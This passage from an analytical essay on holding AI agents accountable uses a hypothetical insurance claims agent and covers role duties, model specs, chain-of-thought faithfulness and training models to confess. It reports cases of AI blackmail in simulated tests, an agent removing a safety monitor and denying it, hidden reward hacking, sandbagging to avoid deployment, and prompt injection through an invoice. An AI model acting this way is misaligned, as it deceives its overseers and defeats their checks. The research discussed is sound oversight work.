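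The 5,000-euro limit is the insurer's own rule, but suppose a statute also forbids claims handlers to close larger claims without a colleague's approval. On the actual approach, the agent broke the statute twelve times. On the fictive approach, the agent didn't break the statute, but a human handler who closed the same claims would have broken it twelve times. The fiction works well enough for most purposes, and lawmakers don't have to invent a new legal category to use it. O'Keefe compares the fiction to calling the King of England's acts unlawful even though nobody can prosecute him.

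His main objection is that AI agents may act in ways that no human could. Suppose the statute also sets a heavier penalty for any handler who closes ten large claims in a week, and the insurer runs twelve copies of the agent, each of which closes one. The penalty would apply if one human had closed all twelve claims, but not if twelve humans had closed one each. The fictive approach gives no guidance on which comparison to make. A law that treated AI agents as actors could specify whether copies count as one actor.

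O'Keefe also argues that the fiction fails for laws that apply only to AI. If a statute forbade AI agents to erase their own memory of a refused claim, it would make no sense to ask whether a human who did the same would have broken it. He adds that rules making employers pay for an employee's wrong presuppose that the employee really committed one.

These are good reasons not to rely on the fiction alone, but they don't show that AI agents need duties of their own. The legislature could require the insurer to ensure that its agents erase nothing, and that duty would fall on the insurer. The actual approach also involves comparison with humans, since the asterisked offence depends on what a reasonable person would have expected.

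The difference matters for accountability. A forum could measure the closures against a fictive duty, but the rule would never have applied to the agent, so the forum would really be inspecting the insurer's equipment.

### Precedents, compliance and procedural rights

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks the legal part of the proposal is the most feasible. Spain recognises "entities without legal personality", such as investment funds and communities of property owners, and authorised unit trusts in Britain are a similar case. These entities can have their own tax identity and separate assets, and they can be sued or penalised, in some cases through a manager or trustee. An AI agent could similarly have money set aside for fines and be required to get a regulator's approval before it starts work.

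These precedents show that the law can attach liabilities to something that is not a person. They are weaker evidence that the thing itself can have a duty, because an investment fund's managers, rather than the fund itself, read regulations and decide to follow them. The funds are not clear cases of duties without rights either, since owning assets looks much like having a right.

Hernandez Delgado is more doubtful that developers can build agents that reliably follow the law. An agent trained to obey the letter of the law may find ways around its purpose, while one trained to follow its spirit must work out what that purpose is, which brings back the disputes about values that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped the law would settle. An agent may also show "performative compliance", obeying while it is being evaluated and stopping when supervision weakens. Hernandez Delgado cites Anthropic's 2025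 tests of 16 models in simulated companies, where every major model tested did something harmful in at least some runs, such as blackmailing an executive. Explicit prohibitions only partly prevented this.

That is a serious objection to trusting such agents, but it does not show that they cannot have duties. People break laws too, and often behave better when the police are watching. In some runs, the models acknowledged the prohibition in their written reasoning before violating it. If that reasoning reflects how they reached their decisions, they look more like agents breaking a rule they understood than like faulty lifts.

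O'Keefe and colleagues report that some participants at the Cambridge workshop worried that the term "legal actor" would draw attention away from developers. Others thought the proposal did not go far enough, because a fair hearing might require giving the agent rights to counsel, to appeal and to raise defences. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that some such rights seem necessary, though far fewer than most legal persons have.

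In the insurance case, a forum that refused to hear about the missing currency information would reach the wrong verdict. But the insurer or an independent investigator could present that evidence even if the agent had no right to do so. Such procedures may protect the accuracy of the judgement without necessarily protecting the agent. They would start to look like the agent's own rights if it had interests that a wrong verdict could damage.

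### A thinner kind of requirement

The last reply to Mill and Darwall is that "must" need not imply blame for failure. A chess program must get its king out of check, but nobody would blame it for an illegal move. Perhaps "must" has much the same sense when we say that the claims agent must refer large claims.

This requirement cannot just be whatever the agent has most reason to do. As Darwall explains in *Why Obligations Can't Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down*, two people can agree that morality most recommends a dangerous rescue and still disagree about whether anyone is obliged to attempt it. Similarly, if the claims agent refers a large claim only when that seems best on balance, it treats the limit as one consideration among others. To follow the limit as a rule, it has to refer the claim even when closing it looks faster and perfectly safe.

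Mason's theory can help describe this thin requirement in more detail, although he designed it for people. He suggests that different kinds of requirement go with different negative reactions, and that only some go with resentment and indignation. If Joe believes that water is safe to drink merely because it looks clear, he breaks a requirement about forming beliefs. The fitting response is to stop relying on what he says about water until he has shown that he can be trusted, which doesn't require anyone to resent him.

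The insurer can respond to the claims agent in the same way. On this model, the agent is required to refer large claims if it would be fitting to stop relying on it for such decisions after it closed them without an excuse, such as missing currency information. People also stop relying on a faulty dishwasher, so to have this duty the agent must also respond to reasons, as in the test with the burst pipe.

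An agent that does so could have a duty in a modest, institutional sense, which is enough for a forum to judge it by a standard of its own. It would not be a moral duty to anyone. Darwall notes that when someone breaks a promise, the person they made it to can forgive them or demand an apology. The insurer can release the agent from its limit by raising it, but the insurer has nothing to forgive. If a customer loses her home because of one of the twelve closures, the agent may have broken its rule, but any wrong done to her was done by the people behind the agent.

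## The duties that come with an AI system's role

If an AI system can have duties in a modest, institutional sense, something must determine what those duties are. For human workers, the job determines many of their duties. A bank teller must balance the till at the end of the day, and so must anyone who takes over the job, whatever that person is like.

In *Role Obligations* (1994), the philosopher Michael Hardimon describes a role obligation as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role. The role's function determines what the obligation requires, and the role itself gives the obligation its force. The content of the claims agent's duties could come from its role in the same way, though the duties would not be moral ones. An insurer needs someone to separate valid claims from invalid ones within a spending limit, so whoever does this work must read the evidence, apply the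 policy and stay within the limit.

Roles appeal to people who want accountability without blame because an organization can define an AI agent's duties in advance, without deciding whether the agent has beliefs or feelings. An insurer, for example, can write the job description before the agent handles any claims. A forum that later reviews the agent's conduct can then judge it by that existing standard.

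In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that each AI system should be held to norms suited to its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role. Much work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values or intentions, assumes instead that a system should satisfy somebody's preferences. They object that preferences record what people would choose but not the values behind the choice, and that people often cannot rank those values on a single scale. The theory of rational choice also doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. An insurer's customer may want a false claim paid, for example, and its manager may want a true one refused, so adding up their preferences would give a poor account of the agent's job.

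Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling defend a related view in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They think AI systems should follow principles from a fair process, so that people can justify the systems' conduct to those it affects. Both proposals describe the standard an AI system should meet, but a system might still be unable to meet it.

### Borrowing duties from the law of agency

The law of agency already contains a detailed set of role duties. In the United States, an agent must be loyal to the principal (the person she acts for), disclose what the principal would want to know, take the care normal in her line of work, and obey lawful instructions. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that AI agents cannot fulfil any of these duties, and that the law's ways of enforcing them don't work on AI agents either.

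Liability cannot deter an AI agent, which has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. Employers often have to pay for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, but courts decide that scope partly by asking whether the employee acted for personal reasons, which makes little sense for a program. Cheong and colleagues conclude that a duty becomes "a design specification" when an AI agent takes over the work, because somebody else has to anticipate each risk and build in the precaution.

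This would be a serious problem if the insurer had to foresee every case, because the agent would then be much like the lift that must stop level with the floor. But an agent that refers both burst-pipe claims to a human is applying the reason for its limit to a case nobody wrote down. It also seems unimportant that the carefulness came from outside, since nurses learn hygiene from their teachers. Whether AI agents can do what the duties require is a harder question, and the answer differs by duty.

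### The claims agent's duties

The claims agent's role plausibly includes at least seven duties.

| Duty | Example of a breach |
|---|---|
| Stay within its authority | Splitting a claim for 7,000 euros in two to get around the limit |
| Take care | Refusing a claim after misreading the surveyor's report |
| Keep records | Leaving a decision, or the evidence for it, out of the file |
| Report its own errors | Noticing that it has closed a large claim and telling nobody |
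| Escalate when unsure | Guessing whether a policy covers a slow leak |
| Refuse unlawful instructions | Backdating a letter so that a claim appears to have arrived late |
| Not obstruct review | Editing the log or switching off a monitoring program |

Current AI systems can usually follow a single clear limit. But Cheong and colleagues cite several studies in which models missed more instructions as the number of constraints or the length of the conversation increased. The insurer can also remove the agent's ability to close large claims, which makes the most obvious breach impossible. The duty then matters mostly for evasions that the software doesn't block, such as splitting a large claim into smaller ones.

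Care is harder to judge. Cheong and colleagues point out that human professions have licensing exams, malpractice cases and professional codes that together establish what counts as competent work. Benchmarks rank AI models but don't give courts a standard of acceptable conduct. This is less of a problem when an AI system takes over an existing job, because the insurer can compare it with a competent human claims handler. Consistency may be the bigger difficulty. In a 2026 evaluation that Cheong and colleagues cite, Rabanser and colleagues found that 14 leading agents had become more accurate over 18 months without becoming correspondingly more reliable. An agent could solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Agents can also make mistakes that a careful person would not, as when one reset an entire mail server to delete one email.

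Record-keeping is the easiest duty to secure, since the software around the agent can log each step automatically. The agent's own statements about its records are less trustworthy than these logs. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from a permanent file, but they were still in the text of its current session.

That agent apparently did not know it was wrong, and an agent cannot report an error it hasn't noticed. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), Constantin mentions a more troubling case from October 2026, in which one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A claims agent that did this would breach both the duty to report its errors and the duty not to obstruct review. Agents can report errors, but an insurer would be unwise to rely on their reports alone.

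An agent can escalate the right cases only if its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose the insurer tells the claims agent to refer any claim on which it is less than 90 per cent confident. If the agent reports 95 per cent confidence on a hundred claims but gets only 80 right, it will refer none of them, and 20 customers will receive a wrong decision. Cheong and colleagues cite evidence that language models are often overconfident when they state their confidence in words. In another of their cases, an agent recognised that it should consult its owner before carrying out a stranger's request, but carried it out without doing so. This seems to be a breach, because the agent had identified the right course of action.

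Models refuse many unlawful requests, but people can often get around their safeguards. Cheong and colleagues also cite Wu and colleagues (2026), who tested 23 language models as shopping advisers. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents, hid the sponsorship, and promoted payday loans when instructed to. Some of this may be lawful, but it suggests that a company can get a model to act against customers' interests just by instructing it to.

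### What developers now write

Developers have begun to publish similar lists. OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Spec is now based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes following relevant professional norms and doing work that people can rely on.

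Most of the claims agent's duties have a counterpart in OpenAI's revised Model Spec. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), models should make errors and risks visible and should not bypass monitoring, correction or shutdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, adds that models should ask for clarification when they need it, make their actions legible, and not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden task. This last rule would forbid the claims agent from having another program close a large claim. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that Microsoft published a draft code of conduct in September that bars its models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning.

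The revision may have lost a useful distinction between misaligned goals and execution errors, which OpenAI (2025) drew in an earlier version. A model that deletes all of a user's files when she asks it to clean up her desktop has pursued the wrong objective, while one that understands a medical question but gives the wrong dose has made an execution error. Mowshowitz notes that the new version groups both under failures originating with the model, and would prefer to keep them separate. A forum would probably agree, because the two kinds of failure call for different remedies.

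Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on comparisons with people. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position. The standards listed for such a professional include doing careful work even if nobody will check it, staying within the authorised scope of a task, and being honest about mistakes. Anthropic also hopes that Claude will take ownership of its mistakes as a mature adult would, without excessive anxiety. A forum that holds Claude to account needs it to be honest about its mistakes, but does not need it to have this mature attitude towards them.

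The two companies differ more over refusal. OpenAI sets firm boundaries and wants its models to voice disagreement without substituting their own judgement for people's. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, and that models should not pursue it autonomously. Many human roles work this way. A hospital porter, for example, doesn't have to work out how to improve the nation's health. Anthropic gives Claude more latitude. As Lawfare describes it, the constitution compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate safety codes, and allows it to refuse even Anthropic's instructions if they are unethical enough. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz quotes a passage asking Claude to refuse openly, as a "transparent conscientious objector". Claude need not give its reasons, but it must not deliberately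 do poor work and pass it off as its best.

OpenAI presents the Spec mainly as a design target. It calls the text a description of how it wants its models to behave, and admits that they do not yet fully reflect it. On that reading, a model that departs from the Spec is more like a product that falls short of its description than an employee who breaks a rule. The new version also calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", which replaces the name of a role with the name of a product. Yet a passage that Mowshowitz quotes refers to OpenAI's instructions, "including those in this document", so the Spec is both a target for the engineers and a set of instructions for the model.

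Anthropic says it wrote its constitution primarily for Claude. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, presents it as an attempt to teach the model how to think as well as what to do. Lawfare finds the language of personhood throughout it, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. The Spec therefore looks more like a list of duties, even though it is mostly about a product and the constitution is addressed to a possible bearer of duties. As with the word "must", the wording of either document cannot settle whether a model has duties, and it matters more whether the model can follow the rules.

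### How well models keep to the specifications

OpenAI has tested this for its own Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) divided the version then in force into 225 requirements and tested them with 596 short conversations. In one, a company has told the model to reply only with a single haiku and a user asks for three to choose from, so the model complies with the Spec if it writes just one.

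Each conversation has a short note on what counts as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking reads the Spec, the note and the answer, and scores the answer from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the answer passes if the median score is at least 6. GPT-4o passed 72 per cent of the tests, o3 80 per cent, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent.

Even the best of these models failed about 66 of the 596 tests. That same model graded the answers, including its own. The researchers checked the scoring notes against answers that humans had labelled, which reduces the concern about self-grading but doesn't remove it. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the tests weight trivial and important requirements equally. Some of the improvement over GPT-4o may also reflect changes to the Spec after OpenAI trained that model.

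*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than a hundred statements in the developers' own specifications. It had each developer's models judge whether the answers complied. A developer that publishes a standard should at least be able to satisfy its own judge, but *SpecEval* found gaps in compliance of up to 20 per cent.

We can learn little about the claims agent from these figures, because Guo and Wolfe tested simple, everyday conversations and left out tasks in which a model acts as an agent. OpenAI measures those tasks internally. An agent's most important duties concern what it does over many steps, often when nobody is watching. A model could write a perfect answer about the importance of reporting errors and still leave a wrongly closed claim uncorrected.

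### Roles with several bosses

An AI claims agent may receive instructions from the company that trained its model, the insurer that uses it, and the customer asking about a claim. Cheong and colleagues think this makes it hard to apply the law of agency, which assumes that each agent acts for an identifiable principal. A human agent can serve several principals only if all of them give informed consent. Customers usually cannot see the insurer's instructions, let alone the training that shaped how the model responds to those instructions.

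Human claims handlers work for an insurer while dealing with customers who want something else, so conflicting demands alone do not rule out an AI system having duties that come with its role. But a company that trains an AI model can directly change how the model reasons, which an ordinary employer cannot do to an employee. An insurer that buys the model may never learn that it favours another company's products.

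OpenAI uses a "chain of command". The company sets the outer boundaries, developers such as the insurer direct the application within them, and users direct the work within what both allow. If a customer asks the agent to approve her 8,000-euro claim immediately, the insurer's limit takes priority.

A ranking resolves conflicts only if the agent knows who is giving each instruction. A customer could hide a sentence in a repair invoice telling the agent that a manager has approved the payment. Cheong and colleagues note that a language model processes everything it reads as part of the same text, and describe a case in which a false display name was enough to gain administrator access. The insurer can reduce the danger by having separate software confirm any approval. If it doesn't, and the agent pays, the fault lies more in how the insurer set up the role than in how the agent performed it.

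A role that affects outsiders should probably also include some duties that nobody in the chain, including the insurer and the customer, can waive. An architect's client, for example, cannot release her from the duty to make a building safe for its neighbours. By contrast, Mowshowitz reports that the new Spec made controlling and communicating side effects a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override. The Spec's firm boundaries still apply, and the change may make little practical difference.

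### Unjust roles

A role can be clearly defined and still be one nobody should fill. The philosopher Arthur Applbaum discusses Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI, later beheaded him, and then executed people for successive revolutionary governments. Sanson could have defended himself by saying he did his job well whoever was in power. Applbaum thinks professional roles cannot justify so much. Hardimon similarly accepts that a role creates genuine moral obligations only if the role is acceptable on reflection.

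Suppose the insurer tells the claims agent to ask every claimant for the same document three times, because many will give up before the third request, and suppose this is legal. The agent could follow the instruction accurately, keep complete records and pass every review. By the standards of its role, it would have done nothing wrong, even though performing better would cause more customers to lose money they were owed.

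The duty to refuse unlawful instructions does not cover this case. Under Anthropic's approach, an agent might still refuse as a conscientious objector. Under OpenAI's Spec, it could receive conflicting guidance to be faithful to what its operator wants and to consider the circumstances of the people affected. An agent that may reject any role it considers unjust could reject a just one by mistake, and how far it may refuse its overseers is disputed.

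A forum cannot solve the problem by judging the agent more strictly, because the agent met a flawed standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal would help, since customers with a say in the agent's role would be unlikely to agree to the three requests. Developers do not yet work this way. Constantin reports that OpenAI asks the public where they disagree with the new Spec, but the company decides what to change. An insurer that writes its own agent's instructions does not have to consult anyone.

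## Whether an AI system can give an account of what it did

Suppose a supervisor at the insurer reviews one of the twelve closed claims, for 7,200 euros of water damage to a kitchen, and asks the claims agent why it closed the claim. The agent replies that the policy excludes damage from rising groundwater and that the surveyor's photographs show groundwater.

The supervisor may want this reply to give a record of what happened, such as which documents the agent opened and which commands it gave. She may instead want a causal explanation of why it closed this claim after referring hundreds of others, or a justification, meaning reasons to think the closure was right. The groundwater exclusion is relevant to whether the insurer owed the customer any money, but it does not justify closing the claim without a human, and it may have had nothing to do with why the agent did so.

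### Records, causes and justifications

An automatic log can supply the record if the agent cannot alter it and the log contains the right information. Regulators already require event logs, and *AUDITA* (2026) examines what those logs would need to contain for anyone to work out what caused a harm. Its proposal for groups of AI agents includes certificates that show what authority people delegated to an agent, and clauses that set out the agent's duties. Without such information, the insurer's log might show twelve closures but not whether the 5,000-euro limit was in force that day.

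The insurer can test the agent's explanation of what caused its decision. Suppose the agent's queue that morning included a message that the team was behind on its target. The insurer can give the agent the same claim 100 times with the message and 100 times without it. If the agent closes the claim 40 times with the message and only 3 times without it, the message was very probably part of the cause, even if the agent attributes its decision to groundwater. Investigators can rarely do this with a person, because a person would remember the first time. The test requires the same version of the model and everything the agent was reading, which is another reason to keep a good record.

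A justification can be sound no matter who thought of it or when. A lawyer can justify her client's conduct without knowing why he acted. Language models are good at writing such justifications, and the supervisor can check them against the policy. But she can learn little about how the agent will handle the next claim from a justification it composed afterwards. When she asks why it closed this one, she probably wants the reasons it acted on. Those reasons would have to both justify the decision and have helped cause it, and an account that meets both conditions is the hardest kind to get from an AI system.

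### Whether a machine can answer for itself

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine cannot answer anyone, if answering means giving one's word. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something commits the speaker to defending it and accepting what follows from it. A parrot that squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red is reliable, but it has not asserted anything. Neither has a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to rescue a favourite toy. Sparrow and Flenady think that AI outputs are like the parrot's squawks, and that these outputs give people a reason to believe something only if a human vouches for them.

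They say this follows from any view on which machines cannot be morally responsible. If so, accountability without blameworthiness faces a serious problem, because the claims agent's innocence would also prevent it from giving an account.

Part of their case is out of date. They observed that ChatGPT could say that red things are coloured but could not stop at a red light. The claims agent can act on what it writes, since it can write that a claim exceeds its limit and then refer the claim. It is also doubtful that Brandom's commitments require moral responsibility. The supervisor can ask the agent to support its statement about groundwater, point out that the statement contradicts the surveyor's report, and stop relying on the agent's statements if the agent has no good reply. People also stop relying on a broken thermometer, but they can't ask it to defend or withdraw its reading.

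Still, Sparrow and Flenady are right that when the supervisor repeats the agent's explanation to the customer, she vouches for it herself. If the explanation turns out to be false, the fact that it came from the AI may partly excuse her, but it does not show that she had good grounds for believing the explanation.

In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) think the real difference between people and machines is vulnerability. Like Pereboom and Caruso, they point out that people often misreport why they acted, and they add that language models do the same, so a poor grasp of one's own reasons cannot be what separates the two. Suppose a doctor's wrong diagnosis leaves a patient disabled. The doctor may not know why she missed the right one, but she has to face the patient, and she could lose her reputation and her livelihood. If an autonomous system makes the same mistake, and the only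 professional involved checks a sample of its results from time to time, nobody is vulnerable in that way.

Vallor and Vierkant also think that answering involves more than giving reasons. If you borrow a friend's car and a passing driver scrapes it, you owe your friend an explanation and probably some help with the police report, even though you did nothing wrong. Someone who has been harmed may care less about the explanation than about an apology, a remedy or a promise of reform. Vallor and Vierkant therefore object that Tigard's "technological answerability" reduces a moral exchange to an exchange of information. They look to the people behind the system for answers, and hope that demanding them will make those people more responsible. *Responsible Agency Through Answerability* (Hatherall, Kekulluoglu and colleagues, 2023), which they co-wrote, has the same aim.

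This seems right about the customer with the ruined kitchen, who has little use for an apology from the claims agent. It is less damaging to the supervisor's inquiry, because she mostly needs information to prevent a thirteenth closure. Bovens's definition of accountability also does not require remorse.

In *Should Care Robots Answer?* (2026), Kropf argues that care robots can be answerable even though they are not accountable in the sense that people are. Answerability has a subjective side, the actor's own reasons, and an objective side, whether an explanation is comprehensible and morally good. If a robot brings a patient's painkillers late, the patient may be entitled to ask why, and the robot can give a clear and considerate explanation. But an answer should also be sincere, and Kropf thinks current systems meet this requirement only in a minimal sense.

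A sincere person says what she believes. It is hard to know what sincerity would mean for an AI system, but people can at least test whether its explanation matches what caused its behaviour, and whether it would still give that explanation if a different one earned a higher reward.

### Explanations that move the blame

Even an accurate explanation can mislead people about who is responsible. Lima and colleagues fear that people will blame a system for the reasons it gives. They cite studies in which people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. They infer that explanations increase this blame, but did not test this in an experiment. They base the inference on research in which people who see someone as acting for reasons also tend to see the act as intentional and blame the person more.

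Their other worry concerns the people a decision affects. A common kind of explanation describes what would have changed the outcome. The claims agent might tell a customer that it would have paid her if she had sent photographs within 48 hours. This may be true and useful, but it makes the refusal look like her doing, although the insurer chose the deadline. A company could exploit both effects and use the algorithm and the customer as scapegoats.

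Lima and colleagues recommend systems that people can understand from the start over systems that explain themselves afterwards. They want a record of the whole process, beginning with the decision to commission the system. They also suggest that a system should declare its lack of agency whenever it explains a decision. That would be awkward for anyone who wants to hold the agent to account, because the agent would begin each account by denying that it was in a position to give one. It would be more useful for the agent to mention the human decisions that mattered, such as who set a 48-hour deadline.

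### Whether written reasoning matches behaviour

Many language models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a way to test whether this text is an accurate account of why the model answered as it did. Researchers gave models the same questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was almost certainly the reason, so an accurate account would include it. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning included it only about one time in four.

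This design has the advantage that the researchers knew the cause, because they had planted it. But a model can follow a hint without working anything out. In a Google DeepMind paper described by METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI systems, Emmons and colleagues found that written reasoning was more faithful when the model needed it for the task. In one experiment, a model had to solve a difficult problem in one science, such as chemistry, while making its reasoning appear to be about another. Neither Gemini 2.0 Flash nor Gemini 2.5 Pro could fool a monitoring model without help.

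The insurer may find the agent's written reasoning a fairly good guide to how the agent worked through a complicated policy. But the agent's explanation of why it ignored the limit may be much less reliable, because comparing 7,200 with 5,000 takes no written reasoning.

A model's reasoning can be good evidence of what it did even when that reasoning is incomplete. OpenAI's 2025 research used a monitor to detect cases where a model had quit a set of tests early to make its program appear to pass. Naru News reports that the monitor caught 60 per cent of these cases from the model's actions alone, and 95 per cent when it also had access to the reasoning. An admission in the reasoning therefore deserves a good deal of weight, though the absence of one proves little.

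The account a model gives at the end of a task can leave out even more. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that the task was to measure its ability to play chess. The model got its moves from a chess engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out such help, and in five further runs the model did not use the engine and lost. So it may have thought in the earlier runs that the engine was allowed. But a forum would want to know about the engine either way, and the model had less reason to leave it out if it thought that using it was allowed.

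### The Gemini case

In October 2026 Google disclosed an accident that shows how training can make a model's reasoning less honest. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Models sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score even though the task wasn't done properly, and developers penalize them for this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that Google accidentally applied such a penalty to a model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by giving up shortcuts or by taking them without writing about them.

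Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words to do with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, but features of its solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

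If the model took 1,000 shortcuts in some period at the start, and the 26 per cent rise in the warning signs means it later took 1,260, then the number it didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459. The number it mentioned would have fallen slightly, from 888 to about 801. Someone who saw only the 61 per cent might still conclude that the penalty had worked.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning had made the model stop mentioning them in the other run. The run was small and not part of any model that Google released, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other systems. But OpenAI had already found much the same thing in a deliberate experiment. *CoT Monitoring* describes how its researchers made a monitor of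 the reasoning part of a model's training. A little of this pressure helped. With more, as Naru News reports, the model cheated less often but did not stop, and its reasoning no longer mentioned cheating.

Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini models are also better than OpenAI's at controlling what their reasoning contains. This calls for extra caution, because a model with such control could keep what a forum most needs to know out of its reasoning.

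The insurer could make the same mistake. If it retrained the claims agent to avoid writing sentences such as "this is over my limit, but closing it would save time", the agent might still close claims over its limit but write only about groundwater.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that follows its answer with a "confession". The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and is also rewarded for the admission.

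*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares confessions to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in. It also explains why the model would not cheat in the confession too. Suppose that an honest attempt at a programming task has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader, so the model does better by cheating. A lie in the confession might also have a 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader, but a true confession can show exactly how the model cheated, which is easy to verify. As long as the grader accepts a true confession more than half the time, the model does better by confessing honestly.

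One experiment tested this with a weak grader that was bad at counting. A typical task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its actual length, and the grader became worse at noticing failures. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model confessed nearly every time it had failed.

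Across tests that OpenAI designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing 4.4 per cent of the time. That seems to be a share of all its answers, not just the bad ones. If the model had broken its instructions in 20 per cent of its answers, it would have failed to confess in 22 per cent of those cases. OpenAI says that most of the omissions came from real confusion, as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not detect its own mistake. It also calls the work a proof of concept and says that the experiments were limited in scale.

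Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. The training made little difference when the model had done nothing wrong, but it made the model much more likely to admit failing an objective when it had misbehaved. The results were worse on one test, in which the model was told that scoring above 50 per cent would prevent its deployment. The model often accurately reported that it had submitted wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

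Confessions also cover only what someone thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues note that written reasoning can reveal problems nobody anticipated, and they recommend using both. But confessions still worked when the model had written no reasoning, so they would suit the claims agent's simplest decisions, where the supervisor may have no reasoning to read.

### Blame and the reporting of mistakes

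People also report fewer mistakes when reporting is dangerous, as the workers at Toyota did. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson studied nursing teams in two hospitals, expecting the better-led teams to have fewer medication errors, but found that they had more on record. This was probably because nurses on those teams felt able to talk about mistakes, so more mistakes were recorded.

Aviation authorities have acted on the same idea. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a fine or suspension. In 2001, Denmark made incident reports confidential and protected the people who filed them, and within a year air traffic controllers were filing many times more. The same law also made reporting compulsory, so the protection may not explain the whole increase.

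As in the Gemini case, a penalty fell on the report as well as on the deed, and reports became rarer. The cause may be very different, though. A nurse keeps quiet because she expects trouble, but a model need not expect or fear anything. If its unreported shortcuts escape the penalty and its reported ones do not, training will make silence more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a method for measuring such pressures by examining why a trait becomes more common during training, without having to assume that the model is afraid.

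The remedies differ too. A hospital has to convince its nurses that nobody will use their reports against them, and one dismissal could destroy that trust. Engineers instead have to keep the model's two rewards separate, and Google's accident shows how easily such a separation can fail. The aviation schemes, like other blame-free reviews, generally exclude deliberate offences. Confessions seem to work better for deliberate cheating than for honest mistakes, which the model may not have detected.

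OpenAI's experiments also do not settle how the insurer could act on confessions without discouraging them. OpenAI promises only that a confession will not count against the model during training, but the insurer wants to do something about the closures it learns of, perhaps by retraining the agent. It could check each confession against the log and penalize the closure but not the confession. Even so, if it learned of closures only through confessions, the agent would be penalized for those it admitted and not for those it hid, so training would again favour silence. To avoid this, the insurer would also have to check a random sample of closed claims, including those about which the agent had confessed nothing.

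## Who may call an AI system to account

So far the insurer's supervisor has asked most of the questions. She can read the files and talk to the agent, but she works for the company that chose the agent and saves money whenever the agent wrongly refuses a claim. The customer with the ruined kitchen might reasonably want somebody else to judge what happened.

### Seven steps and who takes part in them

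Kun breaks accountability for AI into seven steps: delegation, request, response, debate, judgement, sanction and update. He draws them as a Markov chain, a diagram in which each move from one state to the next has some probability. He gives no figures, but if each of the six moves from delegation to update had a 90 per cent chance of happening, only about 53 per cent of cases would get all the way through. Real cases can also go back a step, as when a forum finds its evidence incomplete and asks for more, or skip ahead, as when a question alone prompts an update.

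People delegate the work to the agent. The developer builds the model, and the operator (here the insurer) gives it claims to handle and sets its limits. What the forum learns from its request depends on whom it asks. The agent might talk about groundwater. The insurer could admit that its software let the agent close claims without authority, and the developer might know that the model tends to lose track of limits in long instructions. All three can therefore take part in the response.

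They can all take part in the debate too, but Kun finds that writers on AI accountability often leave this step out. Unlike older systems, a language-model agent can at least reply to the supervisor's objections.

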